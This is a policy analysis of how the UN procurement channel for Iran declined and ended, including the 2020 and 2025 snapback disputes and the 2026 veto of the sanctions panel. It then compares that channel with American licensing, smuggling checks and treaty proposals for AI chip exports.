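
The deal also had no procedure for making Iran return goods it had bought without approval. Albright and Stricker wanted the parties to treat a failure to return them as a breach in itself. The procedure was missing because the rules made exporting governments responsible for stopping unapproved goods from leaving, and covered goods that had already arrived in much less detail.

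As a result, the exporting state had a certificate for a machine and a right to visit it only if the machine had been approved. The IAEA could still ask to inspect a site, but it first needed a reason to suspect it.

Lincy and Mostatabi suggested applying the channel's conditions retroactively to goods sold without approval. If the goods had gone to Iran's nuclear industry, the IAEA would be told where they were and given access. If they had gone to another civilian industry, the exporting state would obtain an end-use certificate, check the goods and, if necessary, require their return until the Council approved the sale. This would have let honest buyers correct mistakes, but the exporting state would have had little leverage over a dishonest buyer who refused, unless that buyer still needed spare parts, software or servicing from the manufacturer.

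## Decline and end of the channel, 2018 to 2026

Governments submitted 13 proposals in the half-year to June 2018, more than in any other half-year, but only 15 in all the years that followed. The table continues the count from June 2018. Each row again shows the final outcomes of the proposals submitted in that period, even if reviewers decided them later.

| Period | Received | Running total | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn |
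|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to early December 2018 | 5 | 42 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2018 to mid-June 2019 | 2 | 44 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-June to mid-December 2019 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-December 2019 to June 2020 | 4 | 48 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| June to mid-December 2020 | 3 | 51 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-December 2020 to June 2021 | 1 | 52 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total since June 2018 | 15 | | 13 | 1 | 1 |

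Very few countries were still submitting proposals. A single state submitted all five in late 2018, as the Joint Commission told the UN Security Council that December. One state submitted all four in early 2020, according to the UN Security Council's *Informe de la Comisión Conjunta al Consejo de Seguridad* (2020), and one submitted all three in late 2020, according to a UN Security Council document from that December. The Commission did not name the state or make clear whether it was the same one each time. If it was, the small recovery in 2020 may reflect orders from just one or two companies.

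The last recorded proposal arrived in the last days of 2020 or the first half of 2021. Geraldine Byrne Nason, the Irish ambassador who was then Facilitator, counted it in the UN Security Council's *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (2021). The Council had approved it by 21 June 2021, when the Secretary-General reported to the Council. Reviews usually took about seven weeks, so the exporting government had probably applied by early May.

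That brought the total to 52 proposals from five states, including some outside the nuclear deal. The UN Security Council approved 37 and refused five, and governments withdrew ten. Reviews took an average of 50 calendar days. Vanessa Frazier, the Maltese ambassador, gave the Council the same totals in June 2024, three years after the last proposal.

Proposals succeeded more often after June 2018. Refusals and withdrawals ended 13 of the first 37 proposals but only two of the last 15. The American departure removed one likely source of objections, and the exporters who still applied may have been those who knew the procedure best. With only 15 later proposals, the difference could also be due to chance.

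### Meetings with nothing to review

The Procurement Working Group kept meeting even after new proposals had nearly stopped. It had met 49 times by December 2019, according to a UN Security Council document of that month, and 99 times by May 2025. It held 43 of those meetings after early December 2020, a period in which the official totals show only one new proposal. In the half-year to May 2025, it met five times with no proposal under review, the Joint Commission told the UN Security Council.

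Since January 2019, the members had been discussing "practical measures" to keep the channel stable. The Commission repeated this statement in successive reports, including the one of May 2025, without describing the measures. By then the Council had no Facilitator, so its president for the month forwarded the report instead.

The channel's control lists stopped changing too. In November 2019, the Facilitator, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that the Council adopt the newest editions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. One Council member put a hold on the proposal a week later, according to the UN Security Council's *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2019). Frazier still cited the older editions in June 2024. Items the group added in the meantime therefore seem to have needed approval only if the exporting government applied the catch-all rule.

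Supplies for light-water reactors, which needed only a notification, continued throughout. In the UN Security Council's *Seventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (2019), Pecsteen de Buytswerve counted four such notifications in the first half of 2019. He counted five in the second half, and his successors counted five in late 2020, seven in early 2021 and 14 in the first half of 2024. These numbers show that at least one supplier was still following Resolution 2231's rules years after the last proposal, but not how much equipment reached the power station at Bushehr, because a notification could cover one crate or many.

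Notifications about the other exempt projects dwindled. The Council received three about Fordow in the first half of 2019, but none in the second half of that year, in late 2020, in early 2021 or in the first half of 2024. It received none about Arak in any of those periods.

### Why so few governments applied before 2018

Governments submitted 37 proposals to the channel in two and a half years. Many officials had expected far more, according to the Washington Institute. A good explanation has to account for why the number was low from the start and why it was rising.

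Bauer and DeLozier partly blamed the banks in their Washington Institute analysis. A carmaker whose supplier had the Council's approval still had to pay for the machine, and international banks were reluctant to handle any Iranian business, especially purchases of dual-use goods. The number of proposals up to June 2018 started low and rose slowly, as one would expect if banks were the main obstacle and some of them gradually gained confidence.

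They are equally consistent with exporters not knowing about the channel. A company that had never heard of it could not ask its government to apply, and outreach would have brought in new applicants only gradually. But outreach should also have brought in new countries, and the number of states using the channel never rose above the five it had reached by June 2018. Either the briefings and standard messages failed, or most countries stayed away for some reason other than ignorance. Germany, which had made about two thirds of the first 16 proposals, clearly knew the rules.

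Fear of publicity or of a formal refusal would have existed from the start and changed little from year to year, so it could have kept the numbers low without affecting the trend.

It is easier to test whether slow reviews discouraged exporters, and the timing suggests they did not. Governments submitted more proposals between mid-2017 and mid-2018, even as reviews lengthened, and fewer over the following year, when reviews became faster. The average review time for all proposals to date fell from just under 51 days in June 2018 to 48 in June 2019, so the nine reviews completed in between must have averaged only about 40 days.

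By December 2019, after reviewers had completed just one more proposal, the average had risen back to 50 days. If the Facilitator calculated both averages in the same way, that proposal took about three months or longer, although the rules allowed little more than ten weeks.

A seven-week wait may still have discouraged companies from applying, or led buyers to order machines just below the control threshold. The official figures would not show either effect.

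Iran's own production is a weaker explanation. Learning to make its own equipment would have reduced Iran's imports over many years, not increased them between 2016 and 2018. Most of the known proposals were also for civilian industries that wanted foreign machine tools and instruments, rather than for the nuclear programme, where Iran had worked hardest to replace imports.

Smuggling is harder to rule out. Bauer and DeLozier described how Iranian firms' history of deception kept Iran's secret supply routes open. It made foreign banks and suppliers wary of the firms, which therefore could not rely on legal trade and kept their old networks. Using the channel required paperwork and a review by several governments, and a buyer with a trusted middleman in Dubai might not have valued the legal status it gave.

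This account also predicts low use from the start. The rise in use up to 2018 suggests that some companies were choosing the legal route, but these may have been honest companies that had gone without the goods under the old ban, not former smugglers.

Several explanations for the channel's low use before 2018 are therefore consistent with the counts. Unfamiliarity with the channel and banks' reluctance to finance sales fit the slow rise in use best. They probably reinforced each other, since a bank that did not understand the channel would have been even less willing to finance a sale through it.

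### Why applications fell afterwards

American sanctions are the explanation that best fits the timing of the decline. After leaving the deal in May 2018, the United States reimposed its sanctions in two stages, in August and November. Many of these were secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with Iran, for example by cutting them off from American banks. A European manufacturer with one customer in Iran and hundreds in the United States had good reason to drop the Iranian one.

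The sanctions also covered much of the channel's business. Bauer and DeLozier warned that purchases by Iran's energy, shipping, shipbuilding and car industries could become punishable under American law from 5 November. Half of the first 16 proposals had been for buyers in the car or oil and gas industries. The Council's approval did not exempt exporters from the American rules.

When proposals fell from 13 to five in late 2018, DeLozier suspected that the sanctions had deterred exporters, but thought the channel handled too few proposals to confirm it. The next reports were more informative, as DeLozier had expected. Governments submitted two proposals in the next half-year and none in the one after that. At their average over the previous two years, nine per half-year, they would have submitted 27 between June 2018 and the end of 2019. They submitted seven, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

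Iran and Russia blamed the sanctions too. In May 2019, Iran's ambassador told the Secretary-General that American pressure had affected the channel's work. The following month, a Russian diplomat complained of an "overt threat" of sanctions against exporters complying with a Security Council decision. Russia sent the Working Group a proposal for "special security mechanisms" to protect them. Both governments had political reasons to blame Washington, but in the Joint Commission's reports the remaining parties, including the Europeans, also expressed regret over the sanctions.

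None of the parties seems to have found a way to protect exporters. In June 2021, the Secretary-General was still urging governments to make trade with Iran possible, including through a European payment scheme called the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges. A payment scheme could have helped a company whose bank refused to handle the payment, but it could not have stopped the United States from sanctioning the company.

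Sanctions may have reduced demand as well as supply. An Iranian carmaker that had lost its foreign partners had less use for a new measuring machine, and Iran had less foreign currency to pay for one because it was exporting less oil. The counts don't show how much of the decline came from exporters refusing orders and how much from buyers not placing them.

On 3 May 2019, the United States announced that anyone who helped Iran exchange enriched uranium for natural uranium would risk sanctions, and that it would no longer permit the storage of Iran's surplus heavy water. Russia's exchange of yellowcake for heavy water, which the Council had approved in 2016, would have been hard to repeat under these rules. The announcement also made it harder for Iran to stay within the deal's limits on its stocks, because the deal required Iran to export its surplus heavy water and to export or dilute its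 surplus enriched uranium. Five days later, Iran announced that it would stop observing those limits, citing the wider economic effects of the American sanctions.

The exempt projects offer a rough comparison. The United States let work on the existing reactor at Bushehr continue in 2019, and notifications for light-water reactors kept arriving. It ended its permission for work at Fordow in December 2019 and at Arak in 2020, but notifications about both had already stopped, so sanctions cannot fully explain why they stopped. Bushehr also had a Russian state supplier, which had less to fear from American banks than a private toolmaker did.

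Seven proposals arrived in 2020 while the sanctions were in force, so the sanctions did not deter every exporter. A small company with no American customers could decide that an Iranian order was worth the risk if it could find a bank. The pandemic postponed several of the Working Group's meetings that spring, but governments still applied.

Applications had already been falling for a year when Iran began breaching the deal in mid-2019, so the breaches cannot have started the decline. They better explain why applications stopped altogether in 2021. That February, Iran stopped applying the IAEA's wider inspection rules, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. A licensing officer who might have approved a machine tool for a car factory in 2017 had much more reason to refuse it by then.

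In April 2021 the parties began detailed talks about an American return to the deal, which gave exporters a more hopeful reason to hold back. An exporter who expected the sanctions to end within months could sensibly wait for the result. The talks failed, so it is unknown whether applicants would have come back to the channel if the United States had rejoined the deal.

Other explanations for the fall in applications are weaker. The American departure should have encouraged exporters, because it removed a government that could have blocked sales. A switch to smuggling would also have reduced applications. The lack of new reports to the UN after 2018 gives little support to that explanation but cannot rule it out. Sanctions probably pushed some buyers towards smugglers, since they made legal purchases harder without removing the need for the goods.

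### The American attempt at snapback in 2020

In August 2020, the United States tried to bring back all the earlier UN sanctions on Iran, which would have closed the channel. It first asked the Council to extend an expiring arms embargo, but only one other member supported its draft. It then notified the Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance" of the deal, the step that starts the process for restoring sanctions, known as snapback. The UN Security Council's *Tenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2020) contains the letters exchanged afterward.

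The dispute was about whether a government could still use the procedures of a deal it had left. The United States pointed out that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant, and argued that its withdrawal did not change the text. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected this argument, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote that the legal position was uncertain and that it was not his role to act as if it were clear.

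On 21 September 2020, the United States declared that the old sanctions were back and that the Council's procedure for approving sales to Iran had ended. The Council continued the procedure and approved at least two more sales. In February 2021, the new American administration withdrew its predecessor's letters. The resolution provided no court to settle such a dispute, so the outcome depended on what the other governments and the UN's staff were prepared to do.

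### The European notice of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the deal, so they did not face the objection that had defeated the United States. In June 2024, they told the Council that Iran's nuclear advances had "hollowed out" the agreement. The IAEA estimated at the time that Iran had 142 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the stock was about 441 kilograms, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

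On 28 August 2025, the three governments notified the Council of Iran's significant non-performance. The process took 30 days and the clause was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October, so late September would have been too late to start. The Council adopted no resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned on 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They held that the notice was invalid, so Resolution 2231 stayed in force until 18 October 2025 and then expired as planned, along with every UN restriction on Iran's nuclear programme. A year later, Russia's delegation told the Council that it had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue and no longer had any basis to discuss it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. France replied that snapback had restored the older resolutions and that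 the Secretary-General had acknowledged this.

Iran had prepared part of its case in June 2024, when its ambassador accused the three European governments of breaking the deal by keeping sanctions they should have ended in October 2023. The Europeans said they had fully complied with the deal. If a government that breaks the deal loses the right to use its procedures, the principle the Europeans had applied to the United States could also apply to them.

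The comparison is limited because the United States had announced its departure and stopped attending, while the Europeans had remained members of the Joint Commission throughout. The resolution allowed a participant to give notice if it believed that another was failing to perform. It did not require the notifying state to have a perfect record or the other members to agree, so its wording favours the European reading. The UN's staff also acted on that reading in 2025, whereas in 2020 Guterres had declined to take a side. However, no ruling obliges Russia or China to accept it.

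### One sale under two readings

Both readings agree that the procurement channel no longer exists. They lead to opposite answers about what may be sold to Iran.

Suppose the Italian company from the earlier example wants to sell its listed measuring machine to the Iranian car factory today. If snapback was valid, the older resolutions again ban the sale of listed dual-use goods, even for a genuine civilian use, and Italy can no longer seek approval through the Working Group's 50-working-day procedure. If snapback was invalid and Resolution 2231 expired, no UN rule prohibits the sale, and the company needs only whatever licences its own government requires.

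In practice, the answer depends on where the seller is. A government that accepts snapback must refuse the sale. Russia and China have said that no UN restriction remains, so a Chinese company selling a similar machine would have to follow only Chinese export law. The factory therefore has good reason to buy from China, and European officials would probably never learn about the order.

Customs officers in countries along the route must also decide whether the restored resolutions call on them to seize the Chinese machine. It might travel through Dubai, for example, and the United Arab Emirates joined France, Britain, the United States and four other countries in June 2026 in calling on all states to apply the sanctions fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). The Emirates could therefore treat the shipment as contraband even though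 China considers it legal.

The dispute matters less for the Bushehr power station, because Resolution 1737, one of the resolutions that snapback restored, exempted most equipment and fuel for light-water reactors. Russia can keep supplying the plant whichever side is right, though the restored rules would require it to notify the Council's sanctions committee.

The status of the machines Iran had already bought is less certain. The Council approved 37 proposals on the condition that the exporting state could check the goods, but on either reading, the resolution that imposed this condition has ended. A right to inspect may survive if the seller wrote it into the contract or the end-use certificate. Enforcing that right would require Iran's cooperation, and relations have become far worse since Iran made its promises.

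Governments had already disagreed about whether the Council had approved a sale. In June 2021, Russia wrote that its 2019 proposal under the missile rule had been approved because nobody had formally objected before the deadline. The Facilitator's records showed it as rejected. Byrne Nason drafted a reply refusing to change them, and a Council member then objected to the draft. That disagreement affected one shipment, whereas the dispute over snapback affects every potential sale of listed items to Iran.

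### Sanctions without investigators

Snapback was meant to restore the old enforcement system as well as the bans. It revived the Council's sanctions committee and authorised a new Panel of Experts to replace the one dissolved in 2016. Guterres proposed members, but the Council never approved them. Appointments required consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*), so the sanctions went a full year without a panel.

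The UN's Iran sanctions committee was also inactive in September 2026. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations. The next day, Russia and China were opposing an effort to reactivate the committee (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September. The United States proposed extending it for another year, and on 17 September eleven members voted in favour, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

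The negotiators had designed snapback so that no permanent member could prevent the sanctions from returning, but the veto showed that one could still block the UN panel meant to investigate violations. The panel needed the agreement of Russia and China to start work and an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto, to continue after its first year.

Jennifer Locetta, the deputy American ambassador, accused Russia and China of trying to hide their own dealings with Iran. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the panel had no legal basis because snapback had been illegal. This matched what Russia had argued since the previous year, but Russia could still have had the motive Locetta alleged. It had also used its veto in March 2024 to end UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea, although nobody disputed that those sanctions were in force.

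After the vote, the United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel through the committee and would instead seek to appoint a committee chair and update the list of people and companies under sanctions. France said it would look for other ways to enforce the measures. One possibility was to copy the arrangement for monitoring North Korea, in which a group of governments created its own team after the UN panel closed. A similar team for Iran could include France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

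Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. If the Security Council had to create it, Russia or China could veto it too. A team that governments set up among themselves would avoid the veto and could publish findings about Russian or Chinese companies without those countries' consent.

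Such a team would depend on information from governments that already want to isolate Iran, including the United States, which has been at war with Iran for much of 2026, so sceptical governments could dismiss its reports more easily than those of a UN panel. It would also have no UN mandate to cite when asking a transit country, which might trade heavily with China, to let its experts examine seized goods.

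The lack of investigators is more serious now than it would have been in 2016, because IAEA inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025. If Iran is rebuilding centrifuge workshops, its orders for foreign carbon fibre, vacuum equipment or machine tools may be among the few signs that outsiders can detect. Some intelligence agencies are presumably watching for such orders, but exporters in other countries no longer have a UN panel to tell them what those agencies find.

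## Vetting sales of AI chips

No international body reviews sales of AI chips. The United States controls most of the trade under its own law, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of dual-use goods. BIS began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the main aim as limiting the ability of rival states, above all China, to buy or build advanced AI chips. The policy also needs the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make the chips or the equipment and materials used to produce them.

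### Licences, destinations and customers

BIS treats sales differently depending on the chip and the country. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the US government still allowed case-by-case sales to China of the H200 processor from Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, in early December 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s there, but it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. Tang and Tran (2026) argued in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would temporarily ease Chinese companies' shortage of computing power without slowing China's effort to make its own chips.

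The United States deals with some other destinations through partnerships with their governments. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as a way to secure markets for American chips and perhaps to build technical safeguards into new data centres.

Sellers do much of the vetting of individual customers. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 1,000 chips and the sale needs a licence. The seller collects the company's registration, address and intended use, and checks its name against the American lists of restricted buyers. Under BIS's guidance, the seller should look for warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business, and ask questions if it finds one. The seller can't avoid this duty by telling sales staff not to discuss the end use. If BIS grants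 the licence, the seller files the shipment details electronically before the goods leave. Unlike the procurement channel, the American procedure has no international review.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are not liable for a reseller's later sales unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the goods. The reseller is liable under American law even if it is foreign. BIS can fine a foreign reseller without another government's help, but a criminal trial may require extradition.

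BIS can also inspect chips abroad, though it has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration asked Congress to give the bureau $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald thought would still leave it short of resources. Inspectors also lack good records to check against. Export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many it has now. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules don't require these logs.

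Nvidia has started to do some of the checking itself. On 30 November 2026 it said that "neoclouds" outside the United States, specialist companies that rent out AI chips, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses data from servers and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 of them (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to some sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). It gave no start date for the software requirement (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*). Like the exporting governments in the Iranian channel,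 Nvidia would be checking its own sales, and it may lose any customer it exposes.

### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed before adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None of the three was law when Scott spoke.

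The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, and of comparable chips to China and other "countries of concern". It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. As with the Security Council's five working days in the Iranian channel, a sale would go through if Congress did nothing. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines.

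The Chip Security Act deals with chips after delivery. The version that a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, meaning a reliable way to tell whether they have gone somewhere unauthorized. The department could choose location checks or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that a data centre could prepare for an inspection it expected. The word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so the strength of this objection would depend largely on the regulations.

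### What is known about smuggling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. In 2024, Belfield had written that most assessments found some smuggling but judged it fairly small.

The most detailed case in Avellar and Grunewald's paper is a 2026 indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, including one of its executives. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle chips to China and prepared for inspections by replacing equipment that had already left with dummy servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The charges are unproven, but any inspector would have to take the weakness they describe seriously, because someone who only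 read the labels would have found nothing wrong.

Avellar and Grunewald give no estimate of how many chips have been smuggled, and neither did Huang in Faisal's account of the hearing. Adding up prosecutions would not produce one, because the total, like that of seizures of goods bound for Iran, would depend on how hard the authorities looked. A usable estimate needs a random sample of all exported chips, including those nobody suspects were smuggled, and one of Avellar and Grunewald's proposals would provide such a sample.

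### Finding out where the chips are

One proposal is for the US Bureau of Industry and Security to pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had gone to China probably could not get back in time. The owner would lose little, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 processors, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

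If 1% of exported chips had gone missing, 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If all 300 chips came back, BIS could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were missing. But 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a large AI cluster. Ruling out a loss of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 requests. At a replacement rate of 0.45%, owners of a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year anyway, so 300 requests would be a minor nuisance, but 3,000 would be a significant burden.

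The calculation assumes that BIS has a complete register of exported chips, which it would first have to create, and that staff can recognise a copied serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

Location checks could cover far more chips. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key that identifies it. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond, there and back, must be within 100 kilometres. A slow answer proves much less, since the network may simply be busy. (Belfield wrote that a chip moved from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late. The difference would be tens of milliseconds, which makes the method more practical than that figure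 suggests.)

CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reported. That is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not one data centre from another across town. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Across a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while the processors themselves can cost around $30,000 each.

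A smuggler could still defeat the system by sending traffic along a roundabout route to hide where a chip is, or by using a fast private line to make it seem closer to a server than it is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were most worried that someone would extract the chip's secret key and use it to respond from another machine. The checks also don't work while chips are in a crate or a warehouse, when they are easiest to divert. If the rules required owners to keep their chips responding, a missing response would at least be a reason to investigate, though broken and stored chips don't respond either.

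Physical inspection requires no new technology. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the data centre would first send the inspectors its inventory, a plan of the racks and the names of the people who would meet them. The inspectors would then check a random sample of serial numbers and test whether the equipment runs, which would have exposed the alleged dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. Video tours directed by an inspector would cost less, but an operator could fake the video with AI, so the inspector would have to make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular server.

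Chip inspections need to start from good records of what left the factory, because an inspector who finds an empty rack still doesn't know where the chips went. International nuclear inspectors faced a harder version of this problem in Iraq, where they visited declared sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to those sites.

### Records and private auditors

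A chain-of-custody record lists everyone who has held a chip, from the manufacturer to the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse logs. They rate this as weak protection on its own because documents can be forged. Tracing also gets harder with each sale. Nvidia sells to some customers directly and to others through server makers or a few large distributors, which supply small resellers around the world.

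Belfield would hold the last recorded owner responsible for any chip that goes missing, which would give resellers a reason to care where their chips go. Companies would report each transfer to a shared register, and Belfield thought the register could start with reports from just six: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those six would cover a large part of the market but few of the small resellers, who probably pose a greater risk.

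BIS does not have the staff to follow all these records, so Avellar and Grunewald want it to accredit private auditors. The auditors could inspect data centres, check whether sellers had investigated their customers properly, and compare a customer's stated use with its real business. No such system exists yet. Accreditation would add inspectors without adding many officials, but an auditor that depends on exporters for work has a reason to be lenient. BIS would therefore need to repeat some audits itself and withdraw accreditation from firms that missed obvious problems.

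### A licence from an international body

Other proposals would take the final decision away from the exporting country. Scher and Thiergart considered a shared control list under which a sale would in effect need an international licence. They thought such a system would be hard to protect against a member that later broke away.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty. Any transfer of AI chips, even within a country, would require at least 14 days' notice to a technical body and its prior approval. The body would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. Members would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s at declared sites open to inspection. The United States and China would lead the system, and each could veto the technical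 body's decisions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", an international agency would approve countries instead of individual sales. The agency would have to find that a country regulated AI development properly before that country could import large numbers of advanced chips. The agency would make far fewer decisions this way, but a dishonest company in an approved country would face no international review.

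### The Iranian precedent in this literature

The procurement channel has had little influence on these proposals. In an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) called it the nuclear deal's "one novel monitoring mechanism", since most of the deal's other checks were familiar inspections applied more often or at more kinds of sites. Baker was describing the history of verification there, and the paper's main argument for AI relies on inspections and on mechanisms built into chips.

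Later authors turned to other precedents. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues studied agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. For the articles on chip transfers, Scher and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, among others. They do not cite the Iranian channel, although their system of notice, review and approval closely resembles it. A detailed comparison therefore has to be inferred from the records of the two systems.

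| Feature | Procurement channel for Iran | American chip licensing, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Two long lists of nuclear and industrial goods, plus a catch-all rule | A narrow class of advanced chips, plus rules on banned users and uses |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good, by Belfield's figures | One to three companies at many steps of production, but many resellers |
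| Volume | 52 proposals in all | Perhaps 1,000 large orders a year (an illustration, explained below) |
| Buyer's government | Had a vote on each sale | Has no vote |
| Silence | Counted as approval | The seller must wait for a licence; the proposed 30-day window for Congress would work by silence |
| Checks after delivery | Exporting state could visit; no reported visits | BIS can inspect; Nvidia is adding its own checks |
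| Penalties | Snapback against Iran, or national law against the exporter | Fines and prosecution, including of foreign resellers |

An outdated control list would cause trouble for an international chip authority sooner than it did for the channel. In 2019, one Security Council member's objection kept the channel on old editions of its lists, but the damage was limited because machine tools change slowly. If a chip list set a fixed level of performance and updates were similarly delayed, the list would gradually cover ordinary computers as they became faster, and reviewers would spend more and more of their time on harmless sales.

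Giving the buyer's government a seat would also have different effects under the draft treaty. China would see which governments objected to which buyers, as Iran did, and would have a veto. In return, China would accept inspections of its own data centres, which no American licence can provide.

Chip licensing has its clearest advantage over the procurement channel in penalties. The parties to the nuclear deal could do little about a minor breach short of snapback. BIS can fine a company, and the United States can refuse to sell it the next generation of chips. A workshop can use a good smuggled machine tool for decades, but Belfield points out that AI companies have to keep buying chips because theirs soon become outdated.

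### A thousand proposals a year

Suppose that exporters sell a million controlled chips a year in orders of 1,000, and that every order needs a separate review. Reviewers would then receive 1,000 proposals a year, about 19 times as many as the channel received in its whole existence. The sales figure and order size are illustrative, not estimates of the market.

That is four proposals every working day. If each review took 50 calendar days, as the channel's did on average, nearly 140 would be open at any time. The channel's Working Group, which normally met every three weeks, would have had almost 60 new proposals to discuss at each meeting, compared with the 13 it received in its busiest half-year.

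The workload looks more manageable when measured in staff. Officials told Albright and Stricker that an agency typically had at most five working days to review a proposal. If each agency spent five full days on every proposal, the total would be 5,000 days of work a year, or about 23 full-time employees. A large government could easily provide that many. Seven governments, each with several agencies, would find it much harder to do the same work at once and then agree. The volume is therefore a stronger argument against copying the channel's committee than against reviewing individual sales.

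Transfers after the first sale could add more work than the sales themselves. The draft treaty requires approval for "any planned transfer", which, read literally, would include sending a faulty chip away for repair. At the replacement rate of 0.45%, a million chips would generate about 4,500 replacements a year. Operators could combine these into batches, and a sensible authority would exempt most of them. But smugglers could then claim that working chips were broken. The draft treats broken chips as working ones until someone certifies their destruction, which closes that loophole but adds paperwork.

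The obvious remedy is to review only large orders. The effect of a size threshold depends on how order sizes vary. If every order were for 1,000 chips, a threshold of 1,000 would catch all of them and a threshold of 1,001 would catch none. The next table divides the same million chips less evenly, again using invented figures.

| Size of order | Number of orders | Chips | Reviews if the threshold is set here | Share of chips covered |
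|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 | 35 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 150,000 | 185 | 95% |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 685 | 100% |

In this example, a threshold of 1,000 chips would remove almost three quarters of the reviews and still cover 95% of the chips. But buyers would know the threshold, and someone who wanted 10,000 chips without a review could place 11 orders of just over 900 each through different companies. If the threshold were 100, the same buyer would need more than 100 orders, which would be harder to arrange and easier to notice. Iranian buyers who similarly sought goods just below the control limits had to accept a less capable product, whereas splitting an order of chips doesn't make the chips less capable.

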